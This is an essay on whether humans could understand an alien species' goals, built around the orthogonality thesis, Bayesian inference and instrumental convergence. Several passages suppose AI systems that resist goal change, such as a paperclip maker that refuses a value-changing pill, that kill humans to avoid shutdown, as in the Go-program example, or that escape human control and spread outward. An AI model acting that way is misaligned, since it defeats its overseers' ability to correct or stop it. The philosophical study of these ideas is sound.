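# Whether humans could understand an alien species' goals, and how little intelligence reveals about motivation

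## Two imagined observers and four meanings of "understand"

Scientists in the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, or SETI, listen for radio signals and look for traces of large-scale technology. A detection would show that some species can build transmitters or power plants, but not what that species wants or whether humans could understand what it wants. Philosophers approach the problem by asking how an agent's intelligence bears on its motives, and some who write about artificial intelligence ask the same about machines. Nobody has observed an alien species, so the literature relies on definitions, thought experiments and comparisons with minds on Earth.

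People have long guessed at alien purposes, and their record is poor. The astronomer Djorgovski (2025) surveyed such guesses, from the Greek philosophers to modern film, in *Imagining the Alien* and found that almost all project human bodies, history and fears onto other worlds. In 1877 Giovanni Schiaparelli thought he saw a network of lines on Mars. He called them channels, translators turned the word into "canals", and Percival Lowell spent years mapping what he took to be a giant irrigation system. Lowell had inferred a civilisation, and then its goal, from lines that were an optical illusion.

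Suppose instead that the contact is real and the humans can observe the aliens clearly. A human expedition reaches a planet whose inhabitants are plainly accomplished engineers. They spend a small part of their effort on feeding and housing themselves. For generations, they have put the rest into one immense collective composition, something like a piece of music, which has no use that the visitors can discover.

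The second observer, less well equipped than the first, is a Neanderthal who watches a university mathematics department for a month. People stare at marks on a wall, add some, rub others out, and argue. Somebody brings them food. By the end of the month they have made nothing that anyone could eat or wear.

William Golding's novel *The Inheritors* has a similar scene, in which the Neanderthal Lok hears a weapon strike the tree beside him and thinks the tree has gained a voice. Lok misreads the weapon itself, whereas the Neanderthal in the mathematics department may see every implement correctly and still have no idea what the work is for.

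### Intelligence, final goals and instrumental goals

Intelligence here means skill at finding ways to achieve goals across many kinds of problem. It doesn't imply any particular goals. A traveler who finds a bridge closed and works out a route by ferry uses the same skill whether she is going to a wedding or a burglary.

Many researchers use "intelligence" in a similar way. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gathered some seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers, picked out the recurring features, and arrived at their own: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), this is among the definitions closest to a consensus. The philosopher Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, similarly uses "intelligence"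 to mean something like skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning. He then defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. This thesis needs its own argument because no definition can establish it.

Some of the definitions that Legg and Hutter collected are less neutral. The psychologist Howard Gardner ties intelligence to solving problems, or creating products, that a culture values. On that definition, the visitors would have to know what the composers value before calling them intelligent, so any inference from intelligence to goals would be circular. The means-ends definition has a milder version of this problem, because an observer needs at least a rough idea of some of a stranger's goals to judge that the stranger is good at reaching them. The visitors can rely on intermediate results, such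 as bridges that stand and lights that come on. The Neanderthal has no such results to go on and might reasonably conclude that the mathematicians are ill.

A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake. An instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps towards a final goal. The explainer *terminal vs instrumental* gives everyday examples. Getting into a car is instrumental, because people do it to be somewhere else, while eating chocolate may be a final goal for someone who simply enjoys it. Ordinary speech blurs the difference. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on artificial intelligence, points out in *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* that English uses the same "I want to" for saving a sister's life and for giving her penicillin.

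One way to tell the two apart is to keep asking what a thing is good for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) gives an example. Helping people in need is good because it meets their needs, and meeting their needs is good, perhaps, because it brings them pleasure. Eventually the only answer left is that the thing just is good. The entry is about what is good, whereas a final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, whether or not it is good, but the same questioning works for both.

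An observer who can only watch cannot ask those questions. In an example from *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. She may prefer the taste, or she may dislike vegetables and eat them for her health. The observer sees the same choice either way, but an assistant that wants to please her should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

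The composers raise the same doubt on a larger scale. Their composition may be a final goal, or it may be their way of keeping the peace between rival clans, in which case their goal is not very alien. The Neanderthal notices that people who stare at marks get fed, and infers that staring at marks is a way of getting food. He may be right about some members of the department, but he would be wrong about the interesting case, the member who wants the proof for its own sake.

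### Stating, predicting, explaining, seeing the point

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) calls understanding "a protean concept in philosophy". Understanding somebody's goal can mean at least four different things.

An observer may be able to state an agent's goal, meaning that she can describe it in concepts she already has. Such a goal is called statable here. She may have predictive understanding, meaning that she can forecast what the agent will choose, whether or not she can state its goal. She may have a causal explanation of the goal, which is an account of how the agent came to have it, for example by natural selection or upbringing. And she may see the goal's point, meaning that she grasps what makes it worth pursuing to the agent. She can see the point without sharing the goal or approving of it, as a teetotaller can see what other people get out of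 an evening in the pub.

The distinction between the last two meanings has a long history in German thought. Thornhill and Miron (2022), in *Notes to Karl Jaspers*, trace the controversy over *Erklären* (explaining) and *Verstehen* (understanding) to a debate between Johann Gustav Droysen and Wilhelm Dilthey about how the methods of the human sciences differ from those of the natural sciences. The distinction applies only roughly to goals, but explaining what caused a person to want something is different from grasping what she sees in it. The two are not entirely separate, since hearing how a friend came to love a dull-looking sport often helps one understand its appeal to her.

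Among humans the four kinds of understanding tend to occur together, which is probably why one word has been enough. In *Humans in Funny Suits* Yudkowsky describes a mechanism that would explain this, which he calls "empathic inference". People predict one another by setting their own brain to imitate the other person's, including a faint copy of its anger and beliefs, and seeing what they would then be inclined to do. Modelling the other brain neuron by neuron is far beyond anybody. He argues on evolutionary grounds that the only minds our ancestors had to model in detail were much like their own. If he is right, a person who runs the imitation gets a forecast and, with little extra effort, a description of the goal and some feeling for its attraction.

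Understanding another mind by imitating it depends on that mind being like one's own. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who watches a Marx Brothers film, has no concept of anything like humour, and cannot tell why anyone would seek out the experience. He adds that the alien needs no pity, because "you've never antled", using an invented verb for a pleasure that has no human counterpart. He offers no experimental evidence, and nobody could run an experiment on aliens. Still, it is hard to dispute the weaker claim that imitation becomes a worse guide as the imitated mind grows less like one's own.

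Once the likeness goes, the four achievements separate. The visitors can state the composers' goal within a week: they want to extend the composition. They can forecast a good deal too. A bumper harvest will free more hands for the work, and an offer of better instruments will find takers. With access to fossils and archives they might even reconstruct how the practice began, say in courtship calls that rival groups made more and more elaborate. They could have all this and still not see the point. (There is also a limit to how well they can state the goal. "Extending the composition" does not settle which extensions the composers would welcome and which they would throw out, and if the standard turns on qualities that humans cannot hear, the visitors have the goal only in outline.)

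The Neanderthal has a different mixture. After a month he can predict the department's routine rather well. He knows that people arrive some time after sunrise, fall silent when one of them goes up to the wall, and leave when the food comes. This is predictive understanding, of the modest kind a dog has when it gets up at the sound of its owner's keys. But the Neanderthal may be unable to state what the people are after. To think "she wants to prove that there are infinitely many primes", he would need the concepts of a prime number, of infinity and of proof. When an observer lacks a concept needed to state another's goal, there is a conceptual gap. It is harder to say whether teaching could close it. The example requires only an observer without those concepts, and makes no claim about what actual Neanderthals could have learned.

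### Unrelated is not the same as unintelligible

Writers on aliens often treat two separate claims as one. Djorgovski, for instance, says in a single sentence that it is plausible that advanced extraterrestrials have little or no interest in humans and that they are incomprehensible to us. Either claim could be true without the other, since the first is about how much their goals differ from ours and the second is about how much we can understand.

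Bostrom imagines an artificial intelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. This goal is very remote from human concerns, yet a child could state it, and anyone could predict in outline what the AI would do. Bostrom himself insists that bizarre final goals do not make an agent's behaviour unpredictable. The causal explanation might also be short, if an engineer built the machine to count sand. Perhaps the only thing we would not understand is the point of counting it.

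The same sort of aim is more unsettling in a human being. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wellbeing welfare utility and quality of life* borrows John Rawls's example of a man whose aim in life is to count the blades of grass in various lawns. He accepts that nobody is interested and that the information is of no use, and he makes no error of logic. We naturally look for some further goal that the counting serves, such as perhaps calming him or keeping his mind off something worse. Such a guess makes sense of him by treating his final goal as an instrumental one. If he rejects every such guess, we still know exactly what he wants, but we have no idea why it should matter to him.

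Much of the evidence offered that aliens would be incomprehensible supports only the claim that they would be different from us. *A Critical Review on the Assumptions of SETI* (2019) objects that anyone searching for deliberate signals has to assume that other species share human aspirations such as enquiry, conquest or colonisation, and finds no reason to think these are universal. Aliens might hide to survive, or have no interest in us. This is a fair objection to the search strategy, but we can understand both indifference to strangers and hiding to survive, which many animals do. The review also raises the problem of telling a signal sent for conquest from one sent out of curiosity, but we understand both of those motives well.

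The opposite mistake is to suppose that what attracts us must attract aliens. Yudkowsky's example is the old magazine cover on which a monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. He suggests that the artist never asked what a creature with a separate evolutionary history would find attractive, and instead treated the woman's attractiveness as a fact about her and the dress that didn't depend on who was looking. Correcting this mistake gives us reason to expect aliens to have unfamiliar goals, but we still wouldn't know whether we could understand them.

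Djorgovski supports the stronger claim with an analogy. Household pets have some intelligence and share a planet and an evolutionary process with us, yet they cannot understand much of human culture or science. We may be in the same position towards advanced extraterrestrial minds. The analogy illustrates this possibility but does not show how likely it is, because it assumes that the gap between us and them resembles the gap between a dog and us in the respects that matter. Djorgovski also suggests that the similarity of imagined aliens may reflect deep limits of the human mind. But that similarity is evidence about what people can imagine, and people can fail to imagine something in advance yet understand it when they meet it. Naturalists, for example, did not have to imagine the mating habits of insects before they could describe them.

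An observer may be unable to grasp a goal even when it is related to his own. The mathematician may be driven by the same curiosity that makes the Neanderthal turn over an odd stone, but he still could not say what she is curious about.

An observer who knows that a species is intelligent can try to infer its goals from the intelligence itself, from needs that most goals share, from what evolution tends to produce, from watching what the species does, or from what its members tell her. Each of these sources can give her one of the four kinds of understanding without giving her the others.

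## Why intelligence alone does not reveal a goal

The visitors could tell that the composers were good engineers well before they had any idea what the engineering was for. Philosophers have had a reason to distrust inferences from ability to aims since the eighteenth century. One such inference is that a species with good engineers probably wants some of the things human engineers mostly work for, which are money, comfort, defence or curiosity. Another is that a species much cleverer than we are may have worked out what is really worth wanting.

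### From Hume to the orthogonality thesis

In 1739 the Scottish philosopher David Hume argued against what he saw as the common view of moral philosophers, that a rational creature ought to govern its passions by reason. He set out to prove that "reason alone can never be a motive to any action". 1000-Word Philosophy's *Reason is the Slave to the Passions* (2021) explains that, on Hume's view, a person's passions settle what she will pursue, and she uses reason to work out how to get it. Her action is irrational only if it rests on a false belief. She is irrational if she jumps out of an aeroplane without a parachute because she thinks she can fly, but not if she jumps because she wants more than anything to see whether she can. Hume held that it would not be contrary to reason for a person to "prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger".

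Hume was writing about human beings, but the orthogonality thesis extends a similar separation to every possible agent. Bostrom pictures intelligence and final goals as the two axes of a graph, on which nearly every point represents an agent that could exist. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not have enough memory for a complicated goal. An agent may also need some processing power before its goal can guide its decisions, and until then it hardly counts as having one. Finally, an intelligent agent with an urgent desire to be stupid would probably not stay intelligent for long.

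He also avoids relying on Hume's claim that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. Even if some beliefs can, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to outweigh them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. Its mind might even be so unlike ours that it has nothing corresponding to a belief or a desire.

Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further with the exceptions and says that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". Some goals refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as the goal of being much less efficient. Others are too unwieldy to use, because an agent that needs five planets' worth of material to write its goal down, or twenty years to check what the goal is, will accomplish little. Armstrong sets both kinds aside and defends a narrower claim, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the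 remaining goals. He does not claim that an agent could move freely from one goal to another. The narrower claim still covers impossible goals, since an agent can try to achieve them. He notes that mathematicians have occasionally tried to prove classical logic inconsistent.

Armstrong first tries to make the thesis plausible by pointing to scientists, whose ethics he finds "all over the map". Darwin was humanitarian and Newton vindictive, and Armstrong's few examples of scientists who did real evil include Shirō Ishii, who ran Japan's biological-warfare programme in the Second World War. These examples are a hint at most, because everyone on the list was human. Bostrom compares the philosopher Hannah Arendt with the comedian Benny Hill. Their personalities seem very different to us, but only because we judge them against other people, and an anatomist examining both brains might not be able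 to tell which was whose. If that is right, the variety among scientists shows that intelligence leaves room for different goals within one small region of the graph, and a different kind of argument is needed for the rest.

### Paperclips for pay

That argument comes from Yudkowsky's *Orthogonality Thesis*. Suppose an alien came to Earth and credibly offered us a million dollars for every paperclip we made. We would have no special difficulty earning the money. We would estimate how many paperclips each plan would yield and look for a plan that yields many. Formally, we would look for a plan π that makes E[N | π] large, where N is the number of paperclips and E[N | π] is the number we expect if we follow π.

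If someone pays us to make paperclips, we have to work out how to make them, which is a question of fact. People will reach the same answers whether they adore paperclips or find them dull. The money gives us a motive to act on the answers, but it doesn't help us find them. A mind with the same ability to find the answers could therefore act on them without payment, simply because it wants paperclips, and it can be as good at making them as we would be for the money.

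A mind that wanted only paperclips would still have reason to do other things that led to more of them. People making paperclips for the alien would still harvest food and eat it, because they couldn't make paperclips if they starved. Similarly, the paperclip maker could study electromagnetism without loving knowledge, as long as it could see, as we can, that the knowledge would be useful later. It would also have a reason to keep its goal. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he can foresee the murders and doesn't want them. The paperclip maker would likewise refuse a pill that made it care about living things, because it would foresee fewer paperclips.

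Yudkowsky distinguishes a weak and a strong form of the orthogonality thesis. In the weak form, at least one possible agent pursues paperclips. In the strong form, such an agent also needs no special twist or blind spot to keep pursuing them, and its only difficulties are those of making paperclips. Both forms cover only goals that we could pursue if we were paid to, which excludes impossible goals such as making the number of apples on a table both even and odd.

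In *Orthogonality*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares use the same argument against the feeling that a clever mind would get bored. They imagine someone who has to sell tiny titanium cubes to feed her family. She doesn't stop when she finds the cubes boring, unless she can find other work that pays as well. A mind that chose its actions only by what produces the most cubes would not stop either, because boredom would not affect its choices. It could go on making cubes even if it could pass a written ethics exam and predict exactly which jokes we would laugh at.

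The same page has a parable about birds who evolved to feel that a nest is correct only if it holds a prime number of stones, so thirteen is correct and nine is not. A young male is sure that advanced aliens would eventually agree, since a species able to travel between stars could easily put the right number of stones in its nests. A female replies that correct nests would not be on the aliens' list of priorities at all, even at the bottom. An alien could learn to tell which numbers are prime, and greater intelligence would help it with larger numbers, but it would still have no wish to count the stones.

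The last step in the paperclip argument needs the most scrutiny. It assumes that a mind with no human wants could have the planning ability of a human paid to plan paperclip production. But that person also has curiosity, fear of failure and impatience with bad ideas, and these motives may contribute to the planning. Nobody has removed the motives from a whole human intelligence and found that the rest still worked. Armstrong offers theoretical support for the step by citing AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that pursues whatever reward signal it is given. However, no computer could run AIXI, and computable versions would need enormous resources.

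Armstrong therefore argues that anyone who denies the thesis must believe there is some goal that no efficient agent could have in the real world. It follows that a human society with a million years, vast resources and every incentive would fail to design an agent with that goal, that any alien society would fail too, and that no evolutionary pressure could ever produce one. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and the claims about designers are. An alien species, though, would have evolved without a designer. A determined breeder with a million years might well produce clever animals that care about prime numbers of stones, but that would not show that nature ever does so unaided.

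### How intelligence changes the odds

*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that almost any pairing of intelligence and goals is possible from the claim that the two are statistically independent, so that learning about one gives no information about the other. Many people who know some statistics read "orthogonal" as "uncorrelated" and take the orthogonality thesis to be the second claim. In an informal poll on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 people chose the answer that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. When the question was worded differently, 10 of 13 chose answers about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, but they suggest that readers are confused. The post mainly objects that Bostrom and Armstrong argue for possibility and show almost nothing about likelihood.

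The paperclip argument shows that an intelligent mind could have the goal of making paperclips, but not how often such minds come about. Yudkowsky points out that if a mind takes a million bits to describe, there are 2^1,000,000 possible minds, and it would be surprising if none of them had some given odd property. But he concedes that this reasoning works for any property, so it gives no reason to expect that minds with a particular one will arise.

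An observer who wants to know what intelligence reveals about a goal needs Bayes's rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

P(goal | intelligence) ∝ P(intelligence | goal) × P(goal)

The vertical bar means "given", and ∝ means "is proportional to". P(goal) is the prior, the probability that a species has the goal before the observer knows whether it is intelligent. P(intelligence | goal) is the likelihood, the probability that a species with that goal turns out intelligent. The observer multiplies the two for each goal and scales the products so they add up to one. If and only if the likelihood is the same for every goal, the scaling cancels it and she ends up with the probabilities she started from, having learned nothing about the species' goal from its intelligence.

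As an example with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 lineages of animals on different planets each have one of three dominant goals: investigating new things for their own sake, outdoing rivals in their group, or keeping to an unchanging routine in one place. Suppose also that curiosity and rivalry favour the growth of intelligence, while keeping to a routine mostly doesn't require it.

| Goal (all numbers invented) | Lineages with this goal | Chance of becoming intelligent | Intelligent lineages | Share of all intelligent lineages |
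|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating new things | 100 | 20% | 20 | 36% |
| Outdoing rivals | 300 | 10% | 30 | 54% |
| Keeping to a routine | 600 | 1% | 6 | 11% |

Before the observer knows whether a lineage is intelligent, she should bet that its goal is routine, which accounts for 60 per cent of the lineages. Once she learns that it is intelligent, the figure drops to about 11 per cent (the shares add up to 101 because of rounding), so the independence claim is false in this example. Six of the 56 intelligent lineages still want only their routine, which shows that high intelligence and a love of routine can go together, as the possibility claim says. If every lineage had had the same 5 per cent chance of intelligence, whatever its goal, the table would have ended with 5, 15 and 30 lineages, and the shares would have stayed at 10, 30 and 60 per cent.

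The example also shows how coarse this kind of inference is. Suppose that half of the routine-lovers want a prime number of stones in the nest and the other half want a square number. Neither taste helps a lineage become clever, so the observer should expect about three intelligent lineages of each sort, and she cannot use intelligence to tell which kind she has met. Intelligence may be evidence for one broad family of goals over another without being evidence for any particular goal within that family. The likelihoods in the table also concern goals that the animals had while their intelligence was growing, so they are of little use if the composers took up composing long after they became clever.

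Anthropomorphism, the habit of giving human traits to nonhuman things, does the most harm in the prior. The essay *Humans in Funny Suits* takes its title from the aliens of film and television, who tend to have two legs and an upright torso and speak good English. Even a creature of pure crystal is a human in a funny suit if she thinks like an English speaker of the late twentieth century. Yudkowsky expects the next alien anyone sees on screen to get angry and show it with the human facial expression for anger. He found the Americans in the 1960 film *Psycho* stranger than most aliens on television.

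In terms of the formula, the screenwriter has put nearly all of the prior on goals that people around him have. When a species turns out to be intelligent, this seems to confirm his guess, because he gave the alternatives too little weight. It is less clear how to correct this. One reader objected under the essay that "beware of assuming aliens are like you" is very weak advice, and that it would be more useful to know when people are most likely to make the error. The objection has some force, because an observer who heeds a general warning may spread her prior more widely but still not know where to put the weight. Even the female bird in the parable has views on where it should go. She would be surprised to meet aliens with a sense of humour, but thinks that love and friendship might arise in quite a few evolved species.

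### Minds that question their own goals

People look for means to their goals, but they also sometimes ask whether a goal is worth having and give it up. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) use this to object to an argument that AI could destroy humanity. One premise of the argument is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and the other is the orthogonality thesis. They think "intelligence" changes its meaning between the two. The thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the sense used so far, but an AI that could escape our control would need general intelligence, the human kind, which includes the ability to step back from a task. They accept the thesis for instrumental intelligence and doubt it for general intelligence.

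An adult who plays chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. She may also stop playing because something more important has come up. Müller and Cannon contrast a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. Then they imagine a hugely improved Go-playing program. In the usual story about dangerous AI, the program realises that it cannot win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think of that could never think that some things are more important than winning at Go.

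Using "intelligence" only in its instrumental sense does not answer their objection, because a species that has built a civilisation can presumably question its tasks as well as we can.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligent agent could reflect on its final goal, but it would need a standard for judging the alternatives. Suppose a paperclip maker considers protecting ecosystems instead. Its goal at that point is still to make paperclips, so it will judge both goals by which would lead to more paperclips. Nearly always, it will keep its current goal. Häggström allows for exceptions. A more powerful AI might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the paperclip maker switches to protecting ecosystems, and promise to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips if it does. The paperclip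 maker would then switch, because switching would lead to more paperclips.

Häggström distinguishes being able to consider a thought from being able to conclude that it is true. An intelligent agent can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, but its intelligence makes it less likely to conclude that the moon is. Similarly, the Go program can consider whether keeping a promise is better than breaking it, other things being equal. If "better" means "wins more games of Go" to the program, it will conclude that keeping the promise is not better.

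This is a good reply for an agent that already has one sharply defined final goal. Häggström admits to "a bit of circularity", because the theory he is defending includes the possibility of such stable goals. He suggests that humans change their goals so readily because we have poor insight into what we want. He may be right, but an alien species might have equally poor insight, and then its goals could shift as it thought about them. If reflection tends to push goals in certain directions, intelligence carries information about goals and the independence claim fails. The possibility claim is harder to overturn. Müller and Cannon would have to show that a reflective mind always abandons a strange goal, but their evidence is only that humans sometimes revise their goals. The composers, for example, may have argued about the composition for centuries and decided each time to continue.

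Häggström credits Armstrong with picturing an agent's goal as a point that moves as the agent reflects, until it comes to rest. Under the orthogonality thesis, it can rest almost anywhere. If reflection led every mind to the same truth about what to do, there would be only one resting place. Between these extremes, there could be a moderate number. Yudkowsky reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano gives significant probability to a similar idea, that only some goals can survive reflection in powerful AI systems. A short list of possible final goals would be very useful to someone observing aliens, even if the aliens' intelligence alone did not reveal which goal they had.

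### Whether cleverer minds would discover what is worth doing

People have long argued that sufficiently intelligent minds would converge on the same goals. They reason that if some things really are worth doing and others are not, a mind clever enough to discover mathematical truths should also discover which things are worth doing, and then do them. Armstrong mentions one such argument, by the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who held that consistency commits every agent to respecting the freedom and well-being of other agents.

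Bostrom answers with a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pain in the normal way, except that he doesn't care at all about pain on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a slight pain on Wednesday, though once Tuesday arrives he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom replies that it may be, but the man could still be superb at predicting and planning, and so count as highly intelligent. In the same way, an agent could plan superbly while lacking whatever it takes to grasp a moral truth.

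Someone who believes in moral truth may object that if the same general power of reasoning finds the truths of both physics and morality, it would be odd for an agent with a great deal of that power to find only the physics. Häggström says this objection requires three things: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is, and knowing it compels the agent to act accordingly. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and philosophers dispute every part of it. Häggström is sceptical, but he concedes that if all three parts hold, most of his defence of the orthogonality thesis collapses.

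In that case the possibility claim would also be false, since no sufficiently intelligent species could have a final goal that conflicted with the true morality. If the third part were weakened to say that moral knowledge usually motivates an agent but can be outweighed by a stronger desire, strange goals would become rarer among intelligent species but would not disappear, and only the independence claim would fail.

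Some philosophers prefer to define intelligence as including reasonable goals, which would make an intelligent paperclip maker a contradiction in terms. Yudkowsky replies that this definition does not change what the paperclip maker can do. If it can build a Dyson sphere, a structure around a star that captures the star's energy, it can do so whatever we call it. He is surely right about this. He also writes that he knows of nobody familiar with the more advanced arguments who still believes that every mind that understands what is right must be motivated by it. His claim is based on the people he has talked to, so it is weak evidence of what philosophers in general believe.

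Even if a cleverer species would follow the true morality, humans might be unable to tell what it wanted, because we would have to know what that morality requires. Häggström cites a possibility from a later book by Bostrom. Suppose that the total amount of pleasure is what objectively matters. A superintelligent agent would then have strong moral reasons to convert all available matter into "hedonium", the arrangement that yields the most pleasure per kilogram. Human visitors who found a species doing this might well conclude that it had gone mad.

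### Whether selection ties intelligence to values

In a more recent criticism, *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) argues that knowledge and values developed together and that an intelligence without built-in values would be helpless. It would face the frame problem, the difficulty of deciding what is relevant when almost anything might be. An agent with ten options at each step, looking twenty steps ahead, would have 10^20 sequences to compare. Heylighen imagines a paperclip maker that tries to remove every possible obstacle to its work. It would have to consider hurricanes, termites, sunspots and nesting birds, then the ways of dealing with each, then how those interfere with one another. For example, replacing wood with metal to keep out termites creates a risk of rust.

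Heylighen thinks living things do not have to evaluate every option, because their values rule out most of them before any calculation begins. An animal spits out a bitter berry without having to learn that it is poisonous. The psychologist Donald Campbell called such mechanisms "vicarious selectors" because they do in advance what natural selection would otherwise do by killing the animal. Heylighen thinks large language models have acquired something comparable, since they pick up human values along with human knowledge when they learn from human writing. He therefore concludes that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them.

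His point about language models bears on independence, because it concerns what one way of making minds tends to produce. The frame problem is a more serious challenge to the thesis. If an agent devoted to a single goal could never handle a complicated world, a large class of supposedly possible minds would be impossible. But the paperclip argument provides an answer. People working for the paying alien could not list every obstacle either, and a million dollars per paperclip would not make them try. They would use rules of thumb, look a few steps ahead and ignore the sunspots. An agent that wanted paperclips for their own sake could do the same. So the frame problem rules out an agent that finds the perfect plan, which intelligence does not require, but not a competent agent with a strange goal.

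Heylighen's argument about origins is stronger. In an animal, the rules of thumb are likes and dislikes, so a species that became intelligent by natural selection has probably kept many wants, a lot of them connected with staying alive. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* also suggests that it may be impossible, or much harder, to model social behaviour without a real sense of social responsibility. If it is much harder, wholly unsocial goals have a low likelihood in the formula, which counts against independence. If it is impossible, their likelihood is zero, and the possibility claim also fails for those goals. The post offers this as a scenario and has no evidence that it is true.

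Other critics of the thesis expect selection to favour intelligence itself as a final goal. In a contest among minds that can improve themselves, one devoted to paperclips would have to work out again what counts as a paperclip each time it revised its understanding of physics, because "paperclip" is a rough category suited to human scale and human uses. A rival that valued becoming more capable would not have to do this, and over a long contest it may pull ahead. These critics do not expect the winners to be kind, and they grant that a clever paperclip maker is possible, but they dispute the assumption that such a mind is as likely as any other.

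The standard reply is that the paperclip maker can pursue capability as a means and lose very little by it, and that, like Gandhi with the pill, it has strong reason to guard its goal while it does so. The dispute then depends on how much an agent loses by keeping a fixed goal through many changes of outlook, which nobody has measured. If the critics are right that the loss is large, an observer should give more weight to the hypothesis that a highly intelligent species wants intelligence for its own sake. She would have trouble confirming it, though, because a species gathering knowledge and power for a different purpose might behave in much the same way.

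## What shared needs and evolution let us guess

Even if a species' intelligence alone doesn't reveal what it wants, an observer may still be able to predict much of what it will do. Bostrom gives three grounds for predicting the motives of a superintelligent machine: design, inheritance, and what he calls convergent instrumental reasons. If competent engineers design a machine to pursue a certain goal, it will probably pursue that goal. A digital mind copied in fine detail from a human brain may inherit the human's motives, although Bostrom warns that the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. The third ground is that some things are useful for almost any purpose, so a forecaster can expect an agent to want them without knowing what it wants them for.

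Bostrom wrote his list with machines in mind, and it needs some adjustment for an evolved species. Nobody designed the composers or copied them from a human. A species that had learned to rewrite its own motives would be partly its own designer, but a forecaster would then have to know what it had wanted to become. Natural selection shaped the composers, as it shaped us, but it need not have shaped a machine. For this reason, Bostrom thinks an artificial intelligence's motives could be far less like ours than a space alien's. Convergent instrumental reasons apply to the composers without adjustment.

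### Needs that most goals share

Even the paperclip maker, which did not value its life for its own sake, had a reason to stay alive. Bostrom generalises this in his instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that certain instrumental goals would improve an agent's chances of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Besides survival, he discusses keeping one's final goals unchanged, thinking better, improving one's technology and acquiring resources. He expects predictions based on the thesis to be more useful for more intelligent agents, because such agents are more likely to notice what would help them.

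An agent can pursue something useful to its aims without feeling any urge towards it. Bostrom gives the example of tax returns. We wouldn't normally say people have a drive to file them, but people with very different aims file them anyway, because trouble with the tax office would get in the way of most of those aims. Even if an alien didn't know what the taxpayers cared about, it could predict that they would file if it understood fines and prisons.

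There are many exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to know much itself. The English handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms may have had good reasons to resist a more efficient technology, since it made their skills worthless. Even intelligence can stop being useful enough to maintain. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its brain.

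Bostrom also points out that we may know an agent's instrumental goals without knowing how it will pursue them. He argues that a superintelligent agent with no serious rivals could build a probe that travels to another star, copies itself using material there and sends the copies further. Once it had built the first probe, the agent could gain a large part of the universe with little further effort. Even if it cared only about its home planet, it could use the extra matter to build computers and defences. Bostrom therefore expects such an agent to spread outwards in a growing sphere.

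Lane's *Self-Preservation and Information* applies the same two goals, survival and resources, to alien civilisations. Lane reasons that hauling matter between stars is less efficient than producing things at home, so the resource worth collecting from elsewhere is information. He also thinks that no civilisation could be sure a stronger one was not within reach, so a prudent civilisation would hide and try to destroy competitors that might become dangerous. He expects no widespread colonisation. Even if we knew that aliens wanted to survive and gather resources, the two forecasts would leave us unsure whether to expect signs of them everywhere or nowhere.

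The two forecasts differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about rivals and transport costs, but final goals could matter too. Lane says that we can know nothing of a civilisation's ultimate goals, and then treats survival and resources as its only goals, because the others are unlikely to affect us unless they concern less advanced civilisations. That exception is large, because a species that cared about other living things for their own sake might decide not to attack us, even if it had as much reason as any other to worry about us.

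### Recognising a machine without knowing its use

A species that pursues instrumental goals will usually build things that help it reach them, and an observer may be able to recognise those things. In *Recognizing Intelligence*, a 2008 post on the blog Overcoming Bias, Yudkowsky imagines landing on an alien planet and finding a gleaming metal machine. Its cables carry large currents and are made of a flexible superconductor, a material with no electrical resistance. Dozens of perfectly meshed gears turn together. He has no idea what the machine is for, but he feels sure that an intelligent species made it. This is puzzling if intelligence is skill at reaching goals, because he doesn't know the machine's goal, and so it is unclear by what standard it is better made than a cloud.

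He answers that he can recognise solutions to smaller problems. Most random shapes would jam or fly apart if they turned against each other. Gears that mesh can carry force from one place to another, and a builder might need that for many reasons, since it is often more efficient to generate force in one place and distribute it. Metal keeps its shape for a long time, so it is useful to anyone who wants to keep doing the same thing.

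This inference depends on an assumption about the builders' goals. If somebody made an object, the probability that it would take the form the observer sees is:

P(object | made) = Σ P(object | goal) × P(goal)

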